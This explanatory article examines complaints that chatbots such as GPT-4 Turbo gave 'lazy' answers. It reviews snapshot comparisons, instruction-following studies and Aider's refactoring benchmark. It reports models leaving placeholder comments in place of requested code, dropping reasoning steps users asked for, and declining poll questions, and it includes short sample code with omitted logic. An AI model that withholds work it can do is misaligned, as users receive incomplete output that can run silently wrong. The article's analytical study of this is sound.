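# Do lazier chatbot answers show a trade-off between human-like behaviour and usefulness?

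## The reports of lazy answers and the claim drawn from them

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. Since 2023, users have complained that newer versions of these chatbots do less of what they are asked to do. The most visible complaints concern code. Someone asks for a working program and receives one in which a placeholder, such as the comment "add logic here", replaces part of the code. Users began calling answers with these placeholders lazy.

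A lazy output is an answer that leaves out part of the requested work even though the model could have done it. An answer that falls short because the problem is too hard for the model does not count. Despite the word "lazy", the definition does not require a motive. It depends only on the answer and on what the same model can produce under other conditions.

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that adds up a list of prices and takes 20 percent off any price above 50. A full answer would be:

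```python
def total(prices):
    result = 0
    for price in prices:
        if price > 50:
            price = price * 0.8
        result += price
    return result
```

A lazy answer to the same request would be:

```python
def total(prices):
    result = 0
    for price in prices:
        # apply the discount here
        result += price
    return result
```

Given prices of 40 and 100, the first function returns 120 and the second 140. Both run without an error, so a user who does not read the code may not notice the missing lines. Anyone who does notice has to write them, and they were the only part of the task that required thought.

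One explanation for lazy chatbot answers is that models become less useful as they behave more like people, because they learned from text that people wrote, and people cut corners. Stated this loosely, the idea is hard to test, and there are more ordinary explanations that don't involve resemblance to people. Most of the discussion goes back to a single episode.

### The GPT-4 complaints, November 2023 to February 2024

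In November 2023, OpenAI had just introduced GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of GPT-4, its most advanced line of models. Late that month, complaints about lazy answers spread on the social network X. *Has ChatGPT really gotten 'lazy'?* (Matsakis, 2023) describes how Matthew Wensing, a startup founder, asked for roughly 50 lines of code and received a few examples to use as a template and finish himself. When he asked for a list of upcoming calendar dates, the model first suggested that he try a different tool.

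The app developer Nick Dobos asked the chatbot to write the game Pong in SwiftUI, Apple's toolkit for building app interfaces, and got code with placeholders and to-do notes. According to Digital Trends, these kept appearing after he told the chatbot to leave them out. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, had better evidence than most because he could compare new sessions with ones he had run in July. He wanted his code fixed, but the newer answers explained how to fix it. Another user complained of "so many responses with 'and you do the rest.'"

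These are anecdotes from people with a reason to be annoyed, and they don't show what share of requests got lazy answers. Matsakis added that two OpenAI employees had publicly attributed at least some of the trouble to a known software bug. The complaints about laziness that Nagpaul (2024) reported in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’* also included some from Reddit users who had asked for a short summary and received an essay. That is poor instruction-following, but hardly an omission of work.

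OpenAI replied through ChatGPT's account on X on 8 December that it had not updated the model since 11 November and that the laziness "certainly isn't intentional". In a second post, which Search Engine Roundtable reproduced, the company rejected the idea that the model had changed itself. It said that differences in behaviour could be subtle, that "only a subset of prompts may be degraded", and that customers and staff might take a long time to notice. In a statement that CIO Dive quoted, OpenAI wrote that training chat models was "not a clean industrial process" and that two training runs on the same data could produce models with different personalities, writing styles and habits of refusal.

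If the model did not change after 11 November, a change in the model cannot explain any difference between its answers in mid-November and in December. But the version in place on 11 November could still have been lazier than the one people were using in October, which would fit both the timing of the complaints and OpenAI's remark that such patterns take a long time to surface. The software around the model could also have changed after 11 November, even if the model did not.

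OpenAI released another version, gpt-4-0125-preview, on 25 January 2024. *New embedding models and API updates* (2024), the company's announcement, described the model as completing tasks such as code generation "more thoroughly" than its predecessor and as "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'". The announcement included benchmark scores for two unrelated products but none for laziness. Outsiders had to test the new model on coding tasks themselves. In a joking post on 4 February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that GPT-4 "should be much less lazy now", as VCPost's *Lazy ChatGPT?* (2024) reported. Neither the post nor the announcement gave a cause for the laziness.

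### How a company makes and serves a chatbot

Several of the possible causes sit at different points in the making of a chatbot, so the order of the steps matters.

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, most of it written by people. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, depending on how such a page would usually continue. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, partly by teaching it to follow instructions and partly through preference training. In preference training, human or automated judges compare answers, and the training makes the kind they prefer more likely. The model's habits will therefore shift if the judges like brevity or cannot tell a complete program from an incomplete one.

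In a July 2023 newsletter piece, AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explained why a chatbot's habits can change a good deal while what it learned in pre-training stays much the same. Pre-training takes months for the largest models, so companies do not repeat it for the same model. The later fine-tuning is far cheaper, and companies do it regularly.

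A developer can get a different model without changing any code, depending on which kind of model name the code uses. A snapshot, such as gpt-4-0125-preview, is a dated version that the provider supposedly leaves unchanged. An alias is a general name that the provider can point to a new snapshot at any time. In January 2024 OpenAI introduced the alias gpt-4-turbo-preview, which would always point to the latest preview, and announced that customers using the alias gpt-3.5-turbo would move automatically from a June 2023 snapshot to a new one.

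The provider or developer usually places a system prompt before the user's message, with standing instructions on matters such as tone, length and tools. The harness is the rest of the software around the model. It selects which files or earlier messages the model receives, sets limits and applies the output, for example by writing code into a file. Behaviour drift is a change in the answers a service gives to the same prompts, whichever layer caused it.

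### Capability and behaviour

Narayanan and Kapoor based their argument on the difference between a model's capability, which is what it can do under some prompt, and its behaviour, which is what it does under the prompt it was given. A model may be able to write all 50 lines but return a template when the prompt is worded a certain way.

The reports from 2023 suggest a change in behaviour rather than a loss of ability. Mollick found that the system could still do the tasks, and Matsakis noted that rephrasing the request sometimes got the work done. In a reply to OpenAI's thread of 8 December (OpenAI, 2023), one user suggested telling ChatGPT that you have no fingers and need the entire thing written out. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) later tested models on requests with several parts. By default, the models dropped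 whole sections of the answer, although they could produce long text when prompted for detail.

The distinction between a change in behaviour and a loss of ability may be little comfort to users, because either can break the working habits and prompts they have built up around a particular model. But it matters for the supposed trade-off, because it determines what the model has lost. If another wording brings back the missing code, the model has not given up any ability in exchange for seeming human, and at most it has acquired a default behaviour that serves some users badly.

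Judging whether an answer falls short also takes some care, because holding back work is sometimes what the company intends and sometimes what the user would want. OpenAI (2025) wrote in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, that the assistant should typically "take a stab at fulfilling the request" even when information is missing. But its examples differ on whether the assistant should ask questions first. When a user wants help with a Valentine's card for their husband, OpenAI approves a set of questions about him and marks a finished generic card as a violation. When a developer wants code translated from Python to JavaScript and nothing else in the output, OpenAI approves the code and marks a question about where it will run as a violation.

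### Three versions of the claim

"Human-like" can refer to tone, to expressed feelings, or to how well a model predicts the choices people make. A model can score high on one and low on another. Usefulness is measured separately, by tests passed, instructions followed, and users' preferences. The supposed trade-off between human-likeness and usefulness is therefore three claims, one for each meaning of "human-like".

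The imitation claim holds that models which copy people closely also copy their shortcuts and slacking. It began as speculation among users. One reply to OpenAI's December thread asked whether a model that is "emulating people" might be less useful in winter, and by mid-December others were wondering whether ChatGPT had learned that people slow down that month, as Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* reported. Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, explained the mechanism more carefully to CIO Dive. The web holds text on physics by both professors and schoolchildren, he said, and a prompt that sets up an expert persona leads the model to match the professors. He thought the December effect itself might well be chance. If the mechanism works as described, a model could also copy diligent people, and one that copied them closely would leave nothing out. Closer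 imitation therefore need not make a model lazier, since the effect would depend on whom it copies.

The conversation claim is that models which write as if talking to a person leave out what a person could fill in. A colleague would understand "the rest of the method stays as it is", but a program that pastes that text into a file would delete the omitted code. The claim comes from *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*, published by Aider, which makes a coding assistant that has models edit files. Aider switched GPT-4 Turbo to unified diffs, a rigid notation for file changes that programs normally read, and found fewer placeholders. It suggested that the model now produced text as if for a program, "not talking to a person". Aider also noted that the notation is common in training data and spares the model the awkward job of wrapping code in another format. The result is consistent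 with the conversation claim, but these other advantages could also have contributed to it.

According to the training claim, training a model to seem more human lowers its performance on tasks. This version is the closest to an ordinary trade-off, because a company would give up some performance to make its model seem more human. The broadest relevant study examined the reverse effect, of training for usefulness on how human-like models are. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled records of psychological experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how well models predicted each person's responses. Base models nearly always predicted people better than the assistants made from those models. The team concluded that the training that makes models useful also makes them worse models of human behaviour, and called this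 a form of "alignment tax", the loss during later training of abilities gained in pre-training.

So training for usefulness made the models less human-like, but this does not show that training for human-likeness would make them less useful. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model given extra training on human responses, and found that it predicted people's behaviour better, even in experiments that were new to it. Post-training can therefore raise human-likeness as well as lower it. However, they report how well Centaur fits human choices, which does not show whether it became a worse assistant.

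The study's main result is that post-training moved the models away from human choices. If lazy answers came from copying people, post-training should, other things equal, have reduced them, yet the complaints are about post-trained assistants. This is only indirect evidence against the imitation claim, because the team studied openly available models and not GPT-4, and few psychological experiments resemble writing a long program.

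Nobody seems to have defended the general claim that chatbots become less useful as they become more human-like. Zaharia described how prompts select a persona, Aider's explanation covered a result with one tool, and Binz and colleagues focused on simulating human participants. Readers have put the general claim together from sources like these.

### What would tell the claim apart from its rivals

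A systematic trade-off would require that more human-likeness brings less usefulness when the model and the computing budget are held fixed, and that this happens repeatedly and across different models. If a provider replaces a large model with a smaller, cheaper one, answers may get worse and also change in tone, but the change of model would explain the decline in quality. Binz and colleagues found that base models predict people better with each generation, and newer models are usually more capable too, so a comparison across generations could miss a real trade-off. A single pair of models is weak evidence either way, given OpenAI's remark about how much training runs differ.

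The rival explanations fall into three groups. First, changes in training may shorten answers for reasons unrelated to human-like behaviour. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* suggests preference training for conciseness, and The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4* relayed a guess that OpenAI had compressed GPT-4 Turbo to save money. Second, changes in the software around the model, such as a bug, a new system prompt or a tighter limit on length, can alter the answers while the model stays the same. Third, the model can seem to have changed when the test, the judge, the tasks or the user's standards have changed instead, which is called evaluation drift. Peter Welinder, then a vice president at OpenAI, had suggested in the summer of 2023 that heavy users notice more flaws.

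Cost could be a reason for either of the first two. Matsakis pointed out that shorter answers save OpenAI money and cited an estimate that running ChatGPT costs nearly $700,000 a day. She found no evidence, however, of a deliberate strategy.

If the imitation claim is right, the same model snapshot should leave out more work when the prompt evokes lazy people than when it evokes careful ones, provided the instructions are equally long and clear. Laziness should also be at least as common in models that predict human choices well as in those that predict them less well. If a training change or a bug is the cause, omissions should begin with a particular release and appear whatever kind of person the prompt evokes.

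A narrower test of the conversation claim would keep the model, the task and the output format the same, and change only whether the reader appears to be a person or a program. If the claim is right, placeholders should become rarer when the reader appears to be a program. If they become rarer only when the format also changes, the harness is the better explanation. Even a clear result would not show where the habit came from, because a preference for short answers learned in chat training could produce the same pattern.

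To test the training claim, researchers would train copies of one model with equal effort, some towards a more human manner and some towards a plain or impersonal one. If the claim is true, only the first group should perform worse. If all the copies get worse, the cause is the extra training rather than human-likeness.

Evaluation drift is the simplest to check, by rerunning the old prompts on the old snapshot with the same settings and grading. If the score hasn't changed but opinions of that snapshot have worsened, people's standards have changed. This check requires the provider to keep old snapshots available. The Decoder reported that, after complaints about an update in the summer of 2023, OpenAI extended access to the March 2023 version of GPT-4 until at least the summer of 2024.

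## Comparisons of dated versions of the same model

In the summer of 2023, OpenAI offered two snapshots each of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5, one from March and one from June. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put the same questions to all four, and their paper became the best-known evidence that GPT-4 had got worse. (This is the same Zaharia who later commented on the December complaints.)

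The paper came out four months before the wave of complaints about placeholders and covers the original GPT-4 rather than GPT-4 Turbo, so it can't show what went wrong that winter. But it measured enough kinds of behaviour to check whether GPT-4 became more human-like as it became less useful.

### The March and June 2023 snapshots

The team sent its questions through OpenAI's API, which lets other programs use a model. This kept the ChatGPT website's own software from affecting the comparison. The team also set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, to 0.1 so that a model would give much the same answer each time.

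The first version of the paper, from July 2023, had four tasks: 500 questions about prime numbers, 100 sensitive questions, 50 programming problems and 467 visual puzzles. For a revised version, the team added 500 composite numbers (whole numbers that have smaller factors) to the 500 primes. They also added a second number task, a medical licensing exam, 1,506 questions from opinion polls, a question-answering agent and a set of simple instructions. These are the main results for GPT-4 in the revised version:

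| Task | Items | Measure | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite? | 1,000 | Correct answers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Prime or composite? | 1,000 | Average length in characters | 638 | 4 |
| Programming problems | 50 | Code accepted as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Programming problems | 50 | Code accepted without formatting marks | 52% | 70% |
| Opinion polls | 1,506 | Questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
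| Sensitive questions | 100 | Questions answered directly | 21% | 5% |
| "Answer yes or no" in square brackets | 200 | Instruction followed | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Leave out "sorry" and "as an AI model" | 100 | Instruction followed | 74% | 19% |

GPT-4 improved on some tests, gaining about two points on the visual puzzles. When it ran the question-answering agent, its score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, partly because the March snapshot had failed to use the format the agent's software required. Its medical exam score fell from 86.6% to 82.4%. Zou told Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very hard to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse. OpenAI had conceded that July that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse".

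### Prime numbers and the choice of questions

The first version of the paper reported that GPT-4's accuracy on prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. This result made the paper famous, but it is not in the table. A typical prompt asked whether 17077 is prime and told the model to think step by step, then answer "[Yes]" or "[No]". All 500 numbers were prime, so the right answer was always "[Yes]".

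Narayanan and Kapoor ran the same test on 500 composite numbers and reported the results in AI as Normal Technology. The March snapshot of GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime, and the June snapshot called nearly all of them composite. They concluded that neither snapshot could tell whether a number was prime, and that only the default guess had changed.

The choice of questions can greatly change the score of the same model. A model that always answers "composite" would score 0% on 500 primes, but 50% on a test of 500 primes and 500 composites. The June snapshot almost always gave that answer. In the revised test, it recognised 499 of the 500 composites but only 12 of the 500 primes, for an overall score of 51.1%. Its score on the primes alone was 2.4%, as in the first version.

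The case that the March snapshot was guessing is weaker. The snapshot classified 840 of the 1,000 numbers correctly. If it did as well on the primes as in the first version, it got 488 primes and 352 composites right, whereas a model that always said "prime" would have got no composites right.

The results probably disagree because the two sets of composites were not equally hard. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. Chen and colleagues included numbers such as 4323, which is divisible by 3. A model that can spot small factors and otherwise guesses "prime" would fail the first set and do fairly well on the second. GPT-4 did get worse at the revised task, but the fall from 84.0% to 51.1% is much smaller than the one reported in the headlines.

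The drop in length looks more like laziness. The June answers averaged four characters, the length of "[No]", although the prompt had asked for the steps. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this but doubted that the steps in the March answers had been of much use. The March snapshot's answer for 19997 listed every possible prime factor up to 139, then stated that none of them divided the number, without showing the divisions.

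In one example from the revised paper by Chen and colleagues, the March snapshot wrote that dividing 4323 by 3 gives 1441 "with a remainder", although 3 times 1441 is exactly 4323, and then called the number prime. Chen and colleagues also printed a March answer about 19997 that gave a quotient for each divisor. The long answers contained some real work and some imitation of work, so their length alone is a poor measure of what the user lost.

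The second number task is better evidence that the missing steps mattered. The task was to count the "happy numbers" in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 19 gives 82, then 68, then 100, then 1. The March snapshot scored 27.0% without a request to think step by step and 83.6% with one. The June snapshot scored 32.0% and 35.2% respectively, and most of the time it answered that the range held just one happy number.

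On this task, asking for the steps added 56.6 points in March but almost nothing in June. Narayanan and Kapoor had criticised the first version of the paper, which did not include this task. The result still does not show whether the June snapshot could have done the steps under another prompt. In slides for a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) maintained that there was "no evidence of capability degradation" and wrote that slightly different prompts were needed to bring out the old abilities.

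### Code that worked but failed the test

Chen and colleagues took their 50 programming problems from the "easy" category of LeetCode, a website for practising coding, and submitted each answer to the site's automatic judge exactly as the model had written it. The judge accepted 26 of the March programs and 5 of the June ones. In the first version of their paper, they reported this as a fall from 52% to 10%.

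The June snapshot had put a line of three backticks and the word "python" above its code, and three more backticks below. Chat windows use these marks to display code in a box, but they cause an error when the program is run. When the team removed everything that was not code, the judge accepted 35 of the June programs, or 70%, while the number of accepted March programs stayed at 26. So 30 of the June programs were correct and had failed only because of the text around the code. With so few problems, the rise from 26 to 35 could be partly luck, but there is no sign that the model had become worse at programming.

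Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the paper's first version had counted the newer model's attempt to be helpful against it. They also wrote that it had not evaluated whether the code was correct. That is not quite right, since LeetCode's judge runs tests, but a correct program with the wrong formatting around it got the same mark as a wrong program. Chen and colleagues maintained that the prompt had asked for only the code, and that ignoring this instruction was itself a problem. The objection about helpfulness and the one about instructions are both valid, since the June snapshot was more useful to a person copying code out of a chat window but less useful to a developer whose software ran the answer directly.

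Neither result involved omitted work. The June answers were about 20% longer than the March ones and had a few more comments. Easy LeetCode problems also have short solutions, so a model is unlikely to leave part of one to the user.

*Evaluating Diverse Large Language Models for Automatic and General Bug Reproduction* (2023), by another team, describes almost the same problem with GPT-3.5. The researchers asked models to write tests that would reproduce reported software bugs. The March snapshot reproduced 164 bugs and the June snapshot only 72. When they read the answers, they found that the June snapshot was doing more than they had asked, writing complete test files where their software expected a single test. After they moved the examples in the prompt to the system message and stressed what they wanted, the June snapshot did about as well as the March one.

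In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) still cite the drop from 52% to 10% as evidence of what providers' silent updates can do, without mentioning the corrected figure of 70%. They also say the drop happened without any version change, although the original study compared two dated snapshots. In their own small test of Anthropic's Claude models, some models added explanations to their code despite instructions to return only code, which suggests that the behaviour that produced the 10% figure persisted.

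### GPT-4 became terser and less human-like

As GPT-4 became less useful between its March and June snapshots, it also seemed less human on the measures that Chen and colleagues reported. If chatbots traded usefulness for human-likeness, it should have seemed more human. In March, GPT-4 answered nearly every poll question. Asked about the future standing of the United States, it replied that the country would become less important in the world. In June it declined to answer the same question, saying "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". It also kept apologising and calling itself an AI model when the prompt had told it not to.

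These measures overlap, which weakens the test. Refusing to give an opinion counts as both less human-like and less responsive to the user's request, so both scores were bound to fall together on the poll questions. The number tasks don't have this problem. In those tasks, GPT-4 left out steps that users had asked for, over the same three months in which it began to present itself more insistently as a machine. That is hard to reconcile with the trade-off, though expressing opinions is only one part of human-likeness, and the team did not test how well either version predicted people's choices.

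The formatting marks are the only June behaviour that resembles what the conversation claim describes. They make sense if the model is writing for a person reading in a chat window, and they prevented a program from using the answer. But the claim is about leaving out what a person could fill in, and here the model only added marks.

The results on following instructions are less dramatic than the table suggests. The June snapshot failed almost every request for a yes or no in square brackets because it capitalised the first letter of the word, which few users would mind. On three simple formatting instructions given separately, it did about as well as the March snapshot, with changes of between −2 and +4 points. But when GPT-4 had to follow two of them in the same answer, removing quotations and adding a comma after each word, it scored 24 points lower in June than in March. This is closer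 to what users mean by an assistant that does half the job, though adding commas is a very different task from writing a program.

Kathy McKeown, a computer scientist at Columbia University, suggested to Scientific American that OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid offensive or dangerous answers and accidentally made it less talkative about prime numbers. More caution would also fit with GPT-4 answering fewer sensitive questions, and with its responses to them shrinking from more than 600 characters to about 140. It doesn't obviously explain the happy-number results. McKeown and everyone else who commented were guessing from outside the company.

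### Later pairs of versions

*Eureka* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a Microsoft Research paper, compares GPT-4o with its predecessor GPT-4 Turbo, the model behind the complaints of November 2023, which the paper calls GPT-4 1106 Preview. GPT-4o did better overall, but it was worse at following instructions about length and gave less complete answers in an information-retrieval test. An update can therefore raise the average and still leave some users with less complete answers.

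Over a longer period, models have become much better at following instructions. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 46 models on 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. A version of GPT-3.5 from November 2023 met all the requirements in 61.6% of the prompts, and GPT-5 did so in 95.9%. When a model had to succeed on ten variants of the same request to pass, the scores fell to 27.9% and 78.4%. The checks would catch a blog post that stopped at 200 words instead of 400, but they don't assess content, so a post padded to 400 words would pass.

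OpenAI's own coding results show the same pattern. In April 2025, it reported that its new model, GPT-4.1, solved 54.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software projects, compared with 33.2% for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. It also said GPT-4.1 made fewer unnecessary edits. On a test of following instructions over several turns of conversation, OpenAI reported a score of 38.3% for GPT-4.1, a gain of 10.5 points, according to iClarified (2025).

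These results count against the idea that newer versions are lazier in general. Testing the trade-off also requires measuring human-likeness, which few comparisons do. The results that best fit the trade-off come from two separate studies of Meta's Llama models. Dong and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3 scored 71.0% under the ten-variant rule, against 57.1% for Llama 3.1. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) compared three Llama releases with the answers of human survey participants and found that Llama 3.3 was the worst match. So the newer model followed instructions better but resembled people less, which is consistent with a trade-off.

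The evidence on human-like behaviour is limited, though. Llama 3.3 matched the direction of the human results on 10 of 14 test pairs and the older releases matched it on 13, a difference of three pairs. Another model in the study scored 71.4% on these 14 pairs but 82.7% on the full set, and the researchers treated the ranking as only indicative.

GPT-5's results also resemble the trade-off but don't clearly show it. GPT-5 broke the fewest instructions of 13 models in *The Instruction Gap* (2026), a test based on questions that companies' assistants answer from documents. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) found that it did worse than GPT-4.1 at one part of emotional support, holding back advice. An AI judge rated answers in 30 scenarios and scored GPT-5 2.44 points lower on this. Its scores for reflecting the user's emotions and keeping a stable persona were each less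 than 0.3 points lower. People often give unrequested advice too, so GPT-5 was not clearly less human-like, and if anything its fault was doing too much rather than too little.

In November 2025, OpenAI presented its next update, GPT-5.1 Instant, as "warmer, more intelligent, and better at following your instructions" than its predecessor. A company's praise for its own product is weaker evidence than a measurement, but it shows that OpenAI did not see warmth and following instructions as conflicting goals.

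Comparing two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite would make a good test of the conversation claim. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that the stable version had a more conversational tone, while a newer preview used more headings and mathematical notation and put tables in 13.9% of its answers, compared with 0.7% for the stable version. These differences in style don't show how complete the answers were, so someone would still have to check which version left more out.

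Chishti and colleagues found newer models returning less in a test of 25 prompts, run by hand on seven Claude models. Given a prompt with missing data, the older Haiku 3.5 produced the requested output, while Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned an empty result because of security concerns. The empty result may have been the better answer, even if a user might call it lazy, and it has little to do with sounding human.

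### Why two dates cannot identify a cause

A company can change the training data, safety rules, preferred answer length and formatting all at once between two snapshots, such as those from March and June. Kapoor suggested to Scientific American that GPT-4's later training might have contained fewer primes and more composites, which would explain the new default guess but not the refusals. Training that rewarded short answers could explain the missing steps. Chen and colleagues could not separate these possibilities because OpenAI did not disclose what it had changed. In *The Instruction Gap*, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 1,202 instructions with step-by-step reasoning switched off and 1,094 with it on. Only that setting differed, so there is much less doubt about the cause.

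Some of the difference between two dated versions is noise. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its poll answers between March and June. When they ran each snapshot twice, 2.8% of the March answers and 7.0% of the June answers changed, so the drift was much larger than the noise. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls such a repeat a null test and argues that studies of drift need one.

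Comparing two runs from the same day may make a model look more stable than it is. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), every model's ratings differed more from one day to the next than between two runs on one day. The researchers thought that running the experiment in the weeks before the US midterm elections might have amplified the effect.

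The choice of dates can also decide the result. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), successive versions of the Chinese model Qwen got better at judging search results up to Qwen2.5 and then got worse. A comparison would therefore show progress if it ran from Qwen1.5 to Qwen2.5 and decline if it started at Qwen2.5. The choice of dates also matters for GPT-5's trouble with unwanted advice, because GPT-5.4 recovered most of the loss.

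Regular measurements can at least show when a change happened. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tested GPT models on the same materials science task for 18 months and traced a sudden jump in errors to 20 November 2024, when OpenAI had changed the service. Two tests a year apart would have shown the same jump without linking it to that day.

Comparing snapshots also assumes that each one stays unchanged, which often seems to be true. In *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?* (2026), a dated GPT-5.4 snapshot solved 93% of 164 coding tasks in the spring and 92% in August. But *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a fixed model's answers changed between June and August, and concludes that the rule for when the model reasons before answering had changed. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven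 Preference Dynamics* (2026), an effect measured with a dated GPT-4o snapshot in May had vanished by June. The paper attributes this to an unannounced update. However, it had only eight runs from each month, and all eight in June gave exactly zero, which a fault in the researchers' own software might also produce.

General model names are even less stable. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested GPT-5 in October 2025 under the same name that a benchmark's creators had used in August. Harmful behaviours such as flattery outweighed good ones by about ten to one in August, but the balance had reversed by October. GPT-4o scored about the same both times, so differences in how the two teams tested are less likely to explain the change in GPT-5.

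Refining a prompt on the old version gives that version an advantage. In *Prompt Migration* (2025), an application passed all its tests with GPT-4-32k, 98% with GPT-4.1 and 97.3% with GPT-4.5-preview. The perfect score suggests that its developers had fitted the prompts to the oldest model, so the slightly lower scores don't show that the newer models were worse at the work. The bug-reproduction team made a fair comparison in 2023 by rewriting their prompt for the June snapshot before judging it.

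## Benchmarks built to provoke placeholder code

The 133 small Python exercises in Aider's test suite, like the LeetCode problems of 2023, were mostly too short to provoke laziness. GPT-4 Turbo was usually lazy on only two or three of them, which were the longest and involved refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). In December 2023, Aider built a new benchmark entirely from refactoring tasks.

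### How the benchmark detects missing code

Aider ran a script over nine popular open-source Python projects to find long methods. A method is a function that belongs to a class, which groups related functions and data. The script found 89 suitable methods, and Aider made each one into a task in which the model had to move the method out of its class and into a standalone function. None of the methods used its class's data, so the model could copy the code almost word for word.

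The tasks suit the definition of a lazy output because the code a lazy answer left out was already in the file given to the model, and copying it takes care but no problem-solving skill.

One task comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The model has to move the method `_set_csrf_cookie` out of the class `CsrfViewMiddleware`, keep its name and update the calls to it. A lazy answer might contain this:

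```python
def _set_csrf_cookie(request, response):
    # ... include original method body ...
    pass
```

Aider's test turns the edited file into a syntax tree, the structure that Python builds when it reads a program. Every assignment, comparison, name and number becomes a node in the tree, but comments do not. In the earlier discount example, the line `price = price * 0.8` adds nodes for the assignment, the multiplication, the number and each use of the name, while the comment "apply the discount here" adds none.

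The function above would fail the test, which requires the new function to have about as many nodes as the old method. The original methods had 100 nodes or more, and this function has only a handful. The file must also be valid Python, the function must be outside any class, and the class must have shrunk by about the size of the method. The last condition catches a model that moves the method correctly but replaces the rest of the class with a comment.

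Aider called this a basic sanity check. A function of the right size would pass even if a detail had changed. A model can also fail without being lazy, for example by writing out all the code but putting the edit in the wrong place. Aider therefore kept a separate count of the tasks in which the model wrote lazy comments.

### Twelve lazy answers, then four

Aider can prompt a model for edits in several formats. In the older format, SEARCH/REPLACE blocks, the model quotes the lines to change and then writes the new ones. In a unified diff, the model puts a minus sign before each line to remove and a plus sign before each line to add.

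With SEARCH/REPLACE blocks, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo passed 20% of the 89 tasks and wrote lazy comments in 12. With unified diffs, it passed 61% and wrote lazy comments in 4. Aider's claim that unified diffs made the model three times less lazy is based on the drop from 12 to 4.

The pass rate rose from 20% to 61%, or by about 36 tasks, but only 8 fewer tasks had lazy comments. Even if all 8 became passes, about 28 of the new passes must have come from something else. The model may have left out code without writing a comment, which would lower the node count but not raise the comment count. Or its edits may have applied to the files more cleanly. The pass rate is therefore a poor measure of laziness, although Aider often used it as one.

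With unified diffs, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 improved by a similar amount, from 26% to 59%. Its maximum possible score was 72%, because 28% of the files were too long for its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. It therefore passed about four-fifths of the tasks it could attempt, while GPT-4 Turbo could attempt all of them and passed 61%. The files that fitted were shorter and probably easier, so this difference is only limited evidence for some users' view that the new model was lazier than the old one. A fair comparison would need GPT-4 Turbo's score on those files alone, which Aider did not report.

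The benchmark is also weak evidence of how common laziness was in ordinary use, because Aider chose tasks that tended to provoke it. On the 133 exercises, GPT-4 Turbo's laziness rate was about 2%.

### Was the model writing for a program?

Aider's explanation, that GPT-4 Turbo had begun to write as if a program would read its output, is the best direct support for the conversation claim. The omissions also fit that claim well, since a user with the file open can see what "include original method body" refers to. A user who asks for a new program and gets "add logic here" is worse off, because the missing code does not exist yet. The benchmark tests only cases where the user already has the original code.

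The two formats also carry much the same information, which supports the claim. Aider told the model to leave out the line numbers that unified diffs normally include, and its software then treated each diff as a search-and-replace operation. The same program read the output in both cases, but the model had to produce a different kind of text.

But the improvement may come from the model's familiarity with unified diffs. They are the standard output of Git, the most widely used tool for tracking changes to code, and Git does not abbreviate the lines it prints. A model that imitates this output will tend to write complete lines whether or not it represents a reader, so the improvement would have nothing to do with conversing with a person.

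Aider changed other things along with the notation. In its system prompt, it told the model to write "high level" diffs, which replace a whole function instead of a few scattered lines. Without that instruction, editing errors rose by 30 to 50%. Its software also repaired faulty diffs, such as ones with a missing plus sign or dropped indentation. When Aider switched these repairs off, errors on the older exercises increased ninefold. Both features could raise the pass rate without making the model more likely to write out code.

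Diffs also need less escaping than JSON, a common notation for data. Escaping means adding extra characters so that code can sit inside another format. Aider found that GPT-4 edited code worse when it had to wrap the code in JSON, partly because the result often contained syntax errors. This can't explain why unified diffs beat SEARCH/REPLACE blocks, which are also plain text and need no such wrapping.

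The JSON results still fit poorly with the conversation claim. OpenAI's function calling, which makes a model fill in JSON fields for another program, is about as unlike chatting as model output gets. If writing for a program were enough to prevent lazy answers, function calling should have worked well, but unified diffs did much better. But the escaping errors may have hidden a real reduction in laziness, and Aider published no count of lazy comments for function calling.

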